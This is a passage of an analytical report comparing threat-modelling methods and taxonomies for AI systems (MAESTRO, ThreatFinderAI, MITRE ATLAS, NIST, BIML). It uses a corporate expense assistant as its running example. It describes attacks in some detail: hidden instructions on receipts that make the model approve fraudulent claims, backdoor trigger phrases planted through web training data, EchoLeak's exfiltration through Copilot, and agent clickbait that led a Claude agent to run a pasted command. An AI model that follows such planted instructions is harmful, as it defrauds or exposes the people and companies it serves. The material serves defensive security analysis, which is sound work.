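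Aviv and colleagues found 48 threats and scored each one separately for five ways of setting up the protocol. Eight threats scored "high" in at least one. There was no complete public AP2 system to attack, so the researchers built a testbed and demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight. These demonstrations are stronger evidence than a list of plausible threats because they show that the attacks can work, though not how often they would succeed against a company's finished product.

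It is also hard to say how much MAESTRO contributed. Aviv and colleagues added their own five transaction phases, five system architectures and 18 attacker capabilities, and took their severity scores from a separate scoring system. A team with that much knowledge of AP2 might have found many of the same threats with STRIDE. To check coverage, the researchers compared their list with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply STRIDE. They also had eight raters independently score the threats' severity.

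Those checks are useful, but the same team compiled the list, built the testbed and ran the attacks. Raters can score only the listed threats, so they can't correct for any that the team overlooked. Two earlier studies by other researchers had found prompt injection and replay attacks against AP2's first version, which supports the general concern about the protocol. It would be a better test of MAESTRO to have separate teams analyse the same system with and without it, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

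### Starting from the assets

An asset-centred method begins with what an attacker could do to each valuable part of the system. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid developed one at Intel because they thought existing approaches scaled badly (*Threat Modeling for AI*, 2025). A team that starts from a catalogue such as ATLAS has to trace the steps of each attack through the product, then do the same for each new one that appears. The researchers wanted a team to analyse the product once and reuse the result.

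In the first phase, the team lists the AI assets at each stage of the system's life, from collecting data to running the model. For each asset, the team records what different attackers could do, such as read it, change it or add to it. The complete record is called the adversary footprint.

In the second phase, the team breaks each known attack into the capabilities it requires. The attack is in scope if the footprint contains all of them; otherwise, the team sets it aside and records why. When a new attack appears, the team only has to break it down and compare it with the existing footprint. Security staff who know nothing about AI can also contribute. For example, a hardware specialist who finds a way to alter a model's stored numbers can record that capability without knowing which attacks it makes possible.

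Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use a backdoor attack as their main example. An attacker trains an image filter to treat pictures containing a certain pattern as harmless, then adds the pattern to an offensive advertisement. The attacker needs to add examples to the training data and put the pattern into a later input, but doesn't need to read or change anyone else's data. A team that considered only break-ins would therefore miss the easiest version of the attack.

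The written procedure is flawed because it checks each requirement separately. The false hotel rule attack needs someone who can edit the policy documents and someone who can file a claim, but the procedure would put it in scope even if no single person could do both. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell teams to distinguish between attackers. A team should keep a separate footprint for each attacker, plus another for any who might plausibly cooperate.

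### Models that the company cannot inspect

For a backdoor in the expense assistant, the second requirement is easy to meet, since any claimant can put a trigger phrase in a receipt. The first depends on how the provider trained its model, which the company can't see. It wouldn't be sensible for the company to trust the provider completely and ignore the threat, or to abandon the model on the assumption that attackers control it.

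Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend writing down what attackers might already have been able to do to the model before the company received it, with a reason for every limit. The reasons can include records of the model's origin, the producer's reputation, and how widely other people have used and studied the model. The company might write:

- Outsiders cannot change the finished model, because the provider is a large company that guards it closely.
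- Outsiders can add to the training data, because the provider collects text from the public web.

Under the second assumption, the backdoor is in scope. A provider's good reputation is evidence that it protects its servers, but much weaker evidence that nobody has planted a few hundred documents on the web for it to collect. Ordinary testing won't rule out a backdoor either, because the testers don't know the trigger phrase.

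The company can still limit the damage. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest comparing a model's output with that of a second model or a source that doesn't use AI. For a hotel bill, the company could check the travel agency's booking record. That is probably safer than using a second language model, which may have learned from the same poisoned pages.

The written assumptions apply to the model, so the company can reuse them in every system that calls it. Each assumption should have a date and a model version, since the provider may update the model.

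An earlier method from Zürich shows the same problem in the diagram. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) tells teams to draw the collection of training data even when they use a ready-made model and the provider collects the data. Teams would have to guess at the details, but a box marked "provider's training data" is harder to forget than a threat that isn't in the drawing. The two ideas work well together when teams write their assumptions beside the box.

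### How well the asset-centred methods have done in tests

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report no user test or measured comparison. They demonstrate their method on Enterprise RAG, a system that answers questions using a company's documents, and conclude that clever prompts might get past its safety filter. A team could have learned the same thing from the first item on the OWASP list. Their argument for reusing the analysis is reasonable, but they were still building the knowledge base of attacks that would make the second phase quick.

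The Zürich researchers did test their method, which comes with a tool called ThreatFinderAI. The user:

1. chooses the most important asset and security goal;
2. draws the system with 72 ready-made symbols;
3. lets the tool extract the assets from the drawing;
4. receives threats that match those assets from ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and a European Union report;
5. keeps the relevant ones;
6. selects defences;
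7. if necessary, estimates the financial risk.

Four experts first read reports and academic papers and found 44 threats to a healthcare data platform. Seven other people, including a pharmacist and a lawyer, then used the tool to analyse the same platform. None of the seven reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. The experts judged that four of them, including the pharmacist, had identified all the relevant threats.

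That is an encouraging result for beginners, but the test was fairly easy. The tool's collection of 96 threats already contained all 44 from the experts, so the participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them, though they still had to discard the less relevant ones. The study had no control group working without the tool. The participants' usability ratings averaged 62 out of 100.

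In a second trial, a law firm considered using a language model to draft objection letters. The tool suggested six threats to the confidentiality of customer data, and the team narrowed them to two: personal data leaking through the prompt and sensitive text appearing in the letter. It then proposed anonymising the data and having someone review each letter.

The financial estimates are less convincing. The firm's worst case for lost customers was five incidents in ten years at 500,000 Swiss francs each, or 2.5 million in total. The firm said it was 90% confident in both limits, but the simulation gave a one-in-five chance of losing more than 2.67 million, which is too high for that level of confidence.

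Outside researchers have since applied ThreatFinderAI and two other methods to a small company's system for processing customers' emails (*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*). They found that the methods gave limited support for identifying supply-chain threats, such as a compromised model from another company. Seven of the company's developers also rated the methods after reading a report of the results, but they had not used the methods themselves.

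## MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems

In several of the methods described so far, the team consults a catalogue of attacks when it has no more ideas of its own. For AI systems, that catalogue is usually ATLAS, which records what attackers, or researchers acting as attackers, have done to these systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers.

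### How ATT&CK is organised

ATT&CK describes an attack in terms of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, a technique is a way to achieve it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of the technique. When the outsider guesses an employee's password for the expense portal, his tactic is credential access, his technique is brute force and his sub-technique is password guessing. When he logs in with the password, his tactic becomes initial access and his technique is "valid accounts".

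MITRE arranges the techniques in a matrix with one column for each tactic. Attackers don't have to follow the order of the columns, and they skip or repeat tactics as they need to. The outsider, for example, went from credential access to initial access, which comes earlier in the matrix.

The current version of ATT&CK, version 20, is dated October 13, 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Its largest part covers company networks and has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Smaller parts cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. Together, the three parts also describe 182 groups of attackers, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns. These records are the evidence for the techniques, and readers can use them to look up who used a technique and when. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations" in the announcement of its new advisory council.

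### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces ATLAS to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE produced with Microsoft in 2020. MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The catalogue has grown quickly since.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
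| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not stated | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The September 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 counts of tactics and techniques come from MITRE's data (MITRE, 2026), and the counts of mitigations and case studies come from EC-Council, a training organisation. EC-Council also counts 170 techniques, but CyberDefenders explains that this total includes sub-techniques. By the July 2026 release, MITRE had added at least four more case studies.

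MITRE (2026), in the data file for that release, links 14 of the 16 tactics to their counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two exist only in ATLAS:

- **AI model access.** The attacker gains some way of reaching a model. At one extreme, he knows everything about its internals. At the other, he can only influence the place where it collects data, such as a street that a camera films. An expense claimant reaches the model through the claims page, which is enough for an injection.
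- **AI attack staging.** The attacker prepares an attack on a particular model. He might poison it, make misleading inputs for it, or train a similar model to practise on. He can do some of this on his own computer, where the defender can't see it.

MITRE has also adapted the tactics it borrowed from ATT&CK to AI. In ATT&CK, "execution" means running malicious code. ATLAS also classes prompt injection as execution, as if a model that follows a planted instruction were a computer running a planted program. STRIDE's closest category is elevation of privilege, so a team that uses both ATLAS and STRIDE should not expect their categories to match.

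### How an entry gets in

ATLAS draws on real-world attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams, according to MITRE's fact sheet. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before hostile attackers do.

Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a project called Secure AI, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Sixteen organisations took part in the phase that ended in April 2026, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and several banks. They helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also began publishing a new release every month. Cunningham and Dotter say the project made it easier to submit an entry, but they don't say what standard of proof a submission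 has to meet.

Each case study in MITRE's file lists an attacker, a target, a date and links to its sources, and those about real incidents also list who reported them. The evidence varies a good deal. The sources for a malicious change to Amazon's Q coding assistant include Amazon's security bulletin, the altered code and a press report. The only account of an attack on the control panels of ClawdBot, a personal assistant, is the researcher's post on X.

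The victim of an attack is sometimes also the one who reported it. According to one case study, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy the abilities of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic is the only source for this account, which may well be accurate. In ATLAS, however, "incident" means that somebody credible reported an attack, whether or not an independent investigator confirmed it.

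The delay before an attack enters the catalogue also varies. MITRE created its record of one demonstration three days after the attack. A criminal operation against Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which MITRE dates to December 2024, entered the catalogue 18 months later, in June 2026. The catalogue may therefore be missing some of last year's attacks.

### Incidents and exercises

MITRE labels each case study either an "incident", meaning a real attack, or an "exercise", meaning a demonstration by researchers. The share of incidents matters because people often value ATLAS as a record of what attackers actually do. Of the 13 case studies numbered CS0047 to CS0059, which MITRE added in the first half of 2026, four are incidents and nine are exercises. The share may differ among older case studies.

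The four incidents are a varied group:

- Somebody added a prompt to Amazon's coding assistant that told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped it from running.
- An impostor published a software package that connected AI agents to the email service Postmark. After it became popular, he released a version that sent him a copy of every email.
- The three Chinese companies copied Claude's abilities.
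- A group known as Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to get into Azure OpenAI accounts, and helped others produce sexual images of celebrities.

Only the first of these involved planted instructions, and it failed, whereas six of the nine exercises used some form of planted instruction and succeeded. OWASP's 2026 ranking showed a similar gap between practitioners' votes and recorded incidents. For the expense assistant, these case studies are good evidence that a hidden instruction can work, but they provide only weak evidence that dishonest employees are using one.

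Some attacks that ATLAS labels "exercise" came very close to being real. In one, a researcher published a poisoned add-on for ClawdBot, and 16 strangers downloaded and ran it within eight hours. He used his access only to warn them, but a criminal could have taken over their computers in the same way.

Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has been shown in a realistic demonstration, and "realized" if attackers have used it in the wild. The level reflects the evidence that MITRE has collected. It doesn't measure how hard the technique is or how often people use it. For example, the July 2026 data rates searching journals and conference papers for information about a target as only "feasible", though anyone can do it.

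At the lowest maturity level, ATLAS also includes techniques whose only evidence comes from research. This places it somewhere between ATT&CK, which relies on real intrusions, and an analytical taxonomy. A team that only wants techniques used in real attacks can filter the matrix by maturity.

### One case study, tactic by tactic

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and documents to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security found it in 2025. MITRE's description of the attack fits six of the ATLAS tactics:

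1. **Resource development.** The attacker writes an email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. **Initial access.** He sends it to an employee of the target company, who doesn't have to open it.
3. **Execution.** Copilot retrieves the email as background for an answer and follows the instructions.
4. **Defence evasion.** The attack gets past a defence against prompt injection, a filter that removes links, and a restriction on which outside addresses the page can contact.
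5. **Collection.** Copilot searches the data that the employee is allowed to see and puts sensitive information into its response.
6. **Exfiltration.** The information leaves the company in a request to a web address that the attacker controls.

The attacker never steals a password or moves to another machine, because Copilot already has the access he needs. A security team that watches for stolen passwords and unusual logins would see very little. The company can protect its information even if it fails to block the third step. If Copilot's responses could not contact any outside address, the injection would still work but the information would stay inside the company. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it.

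### The receipt injection as a chain of entries

The ATLAS case study closest to the expense assistant, "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider", also involves Copilot. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the AI agent security company Zenity, describes an employee asking Copilot for a supplier's bank details. An outsider gets Copilot to give a fraudulent response without taking over anyone's account.

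A team can use the same vocabulary to describe the claimant's attack, in which he hides an instruction in pale grey type on a receipt for a hotel stay that never happened.

| Tactic | ATLAS entry | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Resource development | LLM Prompt Crafting | The claimant writes an instruction to approve the claim |
| Defence evasion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | He puts it in pale grey type that a person would miss |
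| Initial access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | He uploads the receipt to the claims page |
| AI model access | AI-Enabled Product or Service | The agent program passes the receipt to the model |
| Execution | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect | The model follows the instruction and recommends approval |
| Privilege escalation | AI Agent Tool Invocation | The agent program orders a payment that the claimant could not order himself |
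| Impact | External Harms, financial | The company pays for the invented hotel stay |

For the grandmother story, the team would drop the second row, because the claimant doesn't need to hide a story that looks like harmless chatter. The second-to-last entry fits only loosely in either version, because ATLAS describes a model that calls a tool, whereas in the expense assistant an ordinary program makes the call on the model's advice. MITRE lists tool invocation under execution and lateral movement as well, so another analyst could reasonably put it in a different column.

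Writing out the chain makes the team look for ways to catch the claimant at each step. The company could compare the text the model receives with the text a person can see on the receipt, which would reveal the grey instruction. It could also look for employees who file many small claims with odd wording, since they may be testing their prompts.

However, the chain leaves out the company's main mistake, which is that nobody checks a claim before the money goes out, because each entry describes something the attacker does. PHANTOM-B's prompt about over-reliance leads directly to that problem, while a team using ATLAS has to notice that the check is missing between the fifth row and the sixth.

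The chain also has no numbers. Teams can use ATLAS to name the branches of an attack tree like PASTA's, but they still have to find the probabilities by testing or guess them.

### The techniques for agents

Many of the recent additions concern AI agents. Zenity worked with MITRE on the first set, released in September 2025, and says the techniques drew on its own research and its public list of attacks on agents. The following month, MITRE added a tactic for lateral movement, which means moving from one part of a system to another. According to its description, agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

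MITRE added further agent techniques in 2026, including these:

- **AI agent tool credential harvesting.** The attacker uses an agent's tools to look for passwords and keys, for example in shared documents that the agent can search.
- **AI agent clickbait.** The attacker builds a web page that tempts an agent to click a button or copy some code. MITRE's *AI Agent Clickbait* warns that the agent may then run malicious code on the user's computer.
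- **AI service API.** The attacker hides his messages to malicious software in traffic to a legitimate AI service.
- **AI agent.** The attacker takes control of an agent that the victim already runs and uses it to carry out commands. MITRE's *AI Agent* explains that such agents suit this purpose because they can often run commands and reach the internet.

Most of these techniques have a recognisable origin. In May 2025, a researcher who writes as Embrace the Red showed how clickbait works on an AI agent. His web page asked "Are you a computer?" and told the visitor to follow instructions to confirm it. A Claude agent clicked a button, opened a terminal, pasted a command and ran it, which only opened the calculator. Criminals were already using the same trick, known as ClickFix, on people. According to Zenity, the technique for AI services came from SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands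 through OpenAI's Assistants API.

Attacks on OpenClaw prompted another burst of additions to ATLAS. OpenClaw, first called ClawdBot, is an assistant that people run on their own devices and connect to their messaging accounts. Researchers published four attacks on it between January 25 and February 3, 2026. In one, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in the assistant, which then followed the attacker's commands. MITRE recorded all four attacks on February 6 and published an investigation three days later.

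In that investigation, MITRE (2026) reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". It also said that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere, so the seven were presumably new only to the catalogue.

Few of the agent techniques apply to the expense assistant, which doesn't browse the web or keep a memory. But if the company let the agent program look up room prices on a hotel's website, a claimant could set up a website for an imaginary hotel, and the clickbait technique would become relevant. The July data helps narrow the list by marking whether a technique applies to predictive, generative or agentic AI, though ATLAS has no decision tree like the one in OWASP's AI Exchange.

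Arpashree argues in *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI* that the catalogue doesn't cover attacks on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, well enough. She writes for Akto, which sells protection for agents. The gap is at least getting smaller, because MITRE has had case studies of both the Postmark package and a poisoned MCP tool since March 2026. Advice on defence is further behind. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, lists AI agent clickbait but doesn't yet link it to any part of a system that a defender could protect.

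### What defenders use it for

Security teams use ATLAS in much the same ways as ATT&CK. For example, an analyst deciding what to watch for can work out what trace each step in an attack chain would leave and write an alert for it. Some commercial tools help sort threat information. ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes*, for example, describe a threat-intelligence product that uses ATLAS when it analyses documents.

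Red teams use ATLAS entries to plan realistic attacks. The Secure AI project wrote guidance and playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Cunningham and Dotter say that testers can choose which model to attack, and that MITRE plans to build the scenarios into Caldera, its tool for automated attack exercises.

The third use is in incident reports. If one company writes that an attacker "tricked the bot" and another that the attacker "overrode the assistant's guidance", people searching for similar cases will struggle to connect the two. With ATLAS, both can write "LLM Prompt Injection, indirect". Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) makes a similar argument for threat modelling. The consultancy found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlooked security risks or treated them as a box-ticking exercise. It recommends assessing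 ATLAS, a fairly cautious endorsement.

### Attacks that nobody has reported

ATLAS can contain only attacks that somebody noticed, chose to make public and described well enough to record, so it favours some attacks over others.

ATLAS probably underrepresents insider fraud against small internal systems, which is the kind of attack the expense assistant is exposed to. Researchers and security companies look for attacks in order to publish them, but victims have good reasons to keep quiet. If a company discovered that an employee had used hidden instructions to get €5,000 in false claims paid, it would probably dismiss him, fix the system and tell nobody. If he was never caught, the company wouldn't know there was anything to report.

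Popular products also get more attention. Four of the 13 recent case studies concern OpenClaw, and two more concern Microsoft products. A product's share of the case studies doesn't measure its share of the risk from AI. A company's in-house assistant may be just as vulnerable, but researchers have little reason to attack it and most would not have access.

For the same reason, the number of case studies can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is. That would require knowing how many systems attackers had tried it on and how often they had failed, and ATLAS records neither. The maturity levels help a little, since an attack that criminals have used deserves more attention, other things being equal, than one that has only worked in a laboratory. But one unusual case can be enough for a technique to count as "realized".

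ATLAS also leaves out harm that nobody intended. Its tactics all describe an adversary's goals, so it has no category for a model that invents a generous hotel rule and applies it to honest employees for six months.

A record of past attacks can't include the ones nobody has reported, and filling it with guesses would make it unreliable as evidence. It would therefore be unfair to blame these gaps on how MITRE runs the catalogue. But it is a mistake to treat the catalogue as complete, for instance by concluding that a system is safe because the team has checked it against all 101 techniques.

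### Is it too much to learn?

Shostack's comparison table rates ATLAS as taking high effort to learn and to use, and lists its overlap with ATT&CK as a drawback. The effort rating is reasonable. A team can read PHANTOM-B's eight prompts aloud in a minute, while ATLAS has about 170 techniques and sub-techniques and changes every month. Some entries are also hard to tell apart without close reading. A small team with one expense assistant would spend most of its time discarding entries about training data, stolen models and web-browsing agents.

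But the team can use ATLAS without memorizing it. They could find their threats with a shorter list, then check ATLAS to see whether anyone has carried out the few that worry them, and how. Analysts who already use ATT&CK will find ATLAS easier to learn, because it has the same structure and most of the same tactics.

The best argument for the overlap is that attacks on AI systems often include ordinary steps. Storm-2139 began with credentials that customers had left exposed, and the Postmark impostor used a false package name, a trick that predates AI agents. If ATLAS covered only the steps peculiar to AI, an analyst would need two catalogues to describe either attack and would have to switch between them partway through. Shared tactics let the analyst describe an attack as one chain, from the stolen credential to the misused model.

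The overlap works only if the two catalogues stay consistent, and they already differ. In April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK split defence evasion into two tactics, "stealth" and "defense impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS still had the old single tactic in its July release. SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software, advised its customers to search their detection rules for the old name. A company that uses both catalogues now has to keep the old name for ATLAS and replace it for ATT&CK.

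ATT&CK is also adding techniques that involve AI. Version 19 added some, such as "Query Public AI Services", and version 20 added more, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to break into Mexican government systems. Roughly speaking, ATT&CK covers people who use AI to attack ordinary systems, so *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) could sort such attacks by ATT&CK technique. ATLAS covers people who attack AI systems. An attacker who hijacks a company's AI agent and uses it to break into the company's network does both, so an analyst reporting the attack will need entries from ATT&CK and ATLAS.

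## The NIST and Berryville taxonomies of possible attacks and risks

An analytical taxonomy can include attacks known only from research papers or from a system's design, whereas ATLAS relies mainly on attacks that somebody has carried out or demonstrated. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a group of security and machine-learning experts, publishes an analysis of the risks of language models.

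The NIST and BIML taxonomies work somewhat differently from the other instruments. A team can look up named entries in both, as in ATLAS, but an entry doesn't show that any attacker has used the attack. The headings could serve as prompts, but BIML's list of 81 risks is far too long for a meeting. Neither taxonomy prescribes steps for producing a ranked list of threats to a particular system.

### NIST's 2026 draft

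NIST (2026) released the draft of its new edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. The draft refers to "SI systems", short for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order tells US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The draft is therefore broader than the term suggests, and an SI system can be as modest as the expense assistant.

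The taxonomy developed from a draft that NIST (2019) published in October 2019 and replaced in 2023. The January 2024 and March 2025 editions were numbered AI 100-2. According to NIST, the 2025 edition reorganised the material on generative AI and added the first index of attacks and defences. The new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), builds on that series.

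The main change is the emphasis on AI agents. The 2025 edition had less than a page on agent security, and its index had branches for predictive and generative AI but none for agents. The new draft concentrates on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them.

The 2025 edition added an index that gives each type of attack a number, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Vassilev, the edition's lead author, says this lets other documents refer to a specific attack and helps companies build products that check compliance. For example, a buyer could ask a supplier whether it had tested its product against NISTAML.015, instead of asking whether the product was "secure against manipulation".

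### Classifying the receipt injection

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It defines each of these in detail.

| Axis | Main options | The hidden instruction on a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, or generative AI, which produces text or images | Generative |
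| Stage | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Disrupt the service (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity), extract information (privacy), or get round limits on harmful use (misuse) | Integrity, because the model recommends a claim it should flag |
| Capabilities | Control of the training data, the model, its code or its input, or only the ability to send it queries | Control of one document that the model reads, and limited queries through the claims page |
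| Knowledge | Full (white-box), partial (gray-box), or little or none (black-box) | Black-box, unless the claimant helped to build the assistant |

The closest entry is indirect prompt injection. The 2025 index lists it under availability, integrity and privacy with the same number, so an incident report should give the attacker's goal as well as the number. If the claimant typed his grandmother story into the claim form, the entry for direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018) might fit better.

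A team can also use the axes to find threats, by changing one answer at a time:

- **Availability instead of integrity.** The receipt contains a task that keeps the model busy while other employees' claims wait.
- **Privacy instead of integrity.** The hidden text makes the model reveal the amount below which it never flags a taxi fare.
- **Training instead of deployment.** An attacker plants a trigger phrase in text that the model's provider collects. He must also get the phrase into a later claim.
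- **Partial knowledge instead of none.** A former engineer remembers how the company words its instructions to the model, and imitates them on a receipt.

This is slower than reading out PHANTOM-B's eight prompts, but it makes the team consider what each attacker can do and what he knows.

The type of system is the hardest axis to apply. The assistant uses a generative model to sort claims into two groups, which is a predictive task. Vassilev and colleagues recognise that people use generative models for such tasks, but their index lists evasion only under predictive AI. A team that read only the generative half would miss evasion attacks, such as an employee getting dinners with friends approved by calling them "client dinners".

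The 2025 edition also deliberately excludes attacks on the surrounding computer systems, such as guessing the portal's password, which it leaves to ordinary security taxonomies. It likewise excludes flaws that cause harm without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, so it doesn't cover the model misreading an honest employee's hotel bill.

### How BIML arrived at 81 risks

BIML's list includes harm that occurs without an attacker. The institute uses architectural risk analysis, which examines a system's design for ways it could fail. BIML co-founder McGraw says its first analysis, in January 2020, identified 78 risks in a general model of the machine-learning process. In an interview with USENIX, he describes the later work as narrowing that analysis to language models.

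The language-model analysis appeared in January 2024. BIML's summary, quoted in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), says the 81 risks cover both an application and its foundation model, the general-purpose model it runs on. BIML groups most of the risks by component. Others come from the foundation model being a "black box", whose workings outsiders can't inspect, and some affect the system as a whole.

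The procedure resembles STRIDE-per-element, since both go through a system part by part. But the expense assistant's diagram shows the hosted model as a single box, and a team using STRIDE would ask six questions about it. BIML looks inside that box, at both the model and the process that produced it. Its analysts have also already identified the risks, so a team only has to work out which ones matter for its own system.

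Recursive pollution, the top risk on BIML's list, needs no attacker. Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* also reports polluted data among the risks inherent in these models. The pollution is recursive when one model's mistakes reach the web and become training data for later models. Suppose travel websites fill up with machine-written pages that give invented hotel prices. A later model could learn from them that €400 is normal for a room in a small town, and approve inflated claims.

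Another is opacity. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks* (2024) reports that BIML traced more than a quarter of its risks to the lack of visibility into how models reach decisions. Users usually know little about how the provider collected and cleaned its data. The provider may not know much either, because there is too much data to check thoroughly. If the assistant keeps flagging receipts from one country, the company may be unable to tell whether the model learned that country's tax rules from an outdated source.

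As with several of PHANTOM-B's prompts, a dishonest employee could exploit both problems. He could file inflated bills for towns where the model has the wrong prices, and the company would struggle to explain why the model had approved them.

### Who can act on the entries

NIST wrote its taxonomy for everyone who designs, develops, deploys, evaluates or governs AI systems. It also intends the common language to inform later standards and practice guides, though the 2025 edition states that its guidance is voluntary. Evaluators can use the taxonomy's numbered entries to record which attacks they have and haven't tried.

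BIML has a more political aim. According to its press statement in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*, it wants governments to regulate black-box foundation models before the products that other companies build on them. Its analysis includes specific targets for regulation. For instance, a regulator could require a provider to disclose where its training data came from, while a customer with one expense assistant has little power to demand this.

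People who train models can act on more of the entries in both lists than anyone else. NIST pairs its attacks with defences and describes the defences' limits. For example, a trainer can search the training data for poisoned examples, but this works less well when the attacker controls only a small part of the data. Shostack advises companies on both training and using models. He writes on the Shostack + Friends Blog that he finds BIML's analysis helpful for training and ATLAS more relevant to those who operate or call a model.

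A company that only calls a model has fewer options. McGraw counts 23 black-box risks among the 81, and the company can't remove any of them itself. In TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, he says that training someone else's foundation model a little further doesn't remove them either. He adds that they exist in open and closed models, small and large, so the company couldn't avoid them by downloading a model instead.

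BIML nevertheless reasonably includes application developers among its intended readers. A company that knows it can't check what the model learned about hotel prices can stop using the model to judge them. It can use the model just to read the receipt and an ordinary program to compare each bill with a fixed limit for the city.

NIST's taxonomy also helps the same company by recording defences that failed. Vassilev and colleagues describe one group of researchers who bypassed ten methods of detecting misleading inputs, and another who defeated 13 defences with attacks designed for each. Those defences were against evasion attacks, but a company buying a prompt-injection filter should still ask whether the seller tested it against people who knew how it worked.

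### Possible attacks and observed ones

The reason to list possible attacks is that defenders can prepare before anyone suffers one. For example, researchers showed in 2008 that an attacker could poison a spam classifier, about eight years before several large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's filter, which Vassilev and colleagues date to around 2016. In those attempts, attackers sent millions of emails in the hope that later malicious messages would get through.

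Copying a model by querying it has a similar history. Researchers first demonstrated it on simple online prediction services, and ATLAS now includes a case study in which, according to Anthropic, three companies used millions of queries to copy Claude's abilities.

One objection to these taxonomies is that many entries are academic. Vassilev and colleagues mention more than 11,000 papers on attacks on machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, but describe only a handful of real cases. Researchers have reasons to publish an ingenious attack even if no criminal would bother with it. A team that worked through every published variation could spend its whole budget on attacks that will never happen and leave basic weaknesses unfixed, such as a portal that requires only a password.

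Real cases of evasion suggest that the general categories are sound but that the published techniques are often more sophisticated than attackers need. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many of them by people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. They wore masks, made deepfakes or used pictures of other people. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Much of the research on evasion is about calculating changes to an image that are too small for a person to see, but a disguise such as a wig can fool the checks without any such calculation.

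Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that supports the same conclusion. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to mislead it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the best change. However, the 100 samples don't show how common evasion is, because the detector would not have marked an attack as uncertain if the attack had fooled it completely. The ID.me figure has the same limitation, since it counts only the attempts the company noticed.

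For the expense assistant, this means the company should worry first about an employee who photographs an old receipt with his thumb over the date, and then about one who calculates invisible changes to the picture. Both are evasion, and a rule that rejects any receipt without a legible date would stop the first.

Poisoning is harder to carry out, because the attacker needs some control over training. Besides the attempts on Gmail, Vassilev and colleagues describe two cases. In one, users of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, corrupted it in less than 24 hours. In the other, someone submitted altered samples of one ransomware family to the security service VirusTotal, which then misclassified that family. All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders supplied.

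The expense assistant's model doesn't learn from claims, so employees can't poison it this way. If the company started training a model on its past decisions, an employee could file many small claims with the same odd wording, get them approved, and later use that wording on a large one.

The 2025 edition has sections on real-world evasion and poisoning, but none on real-world privacy attacks, such as working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice them because the attacker only has to send queries that look like ordinary use. The evasion and poisoning cases with dates are from 2016 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about attacks on today's AI agents.

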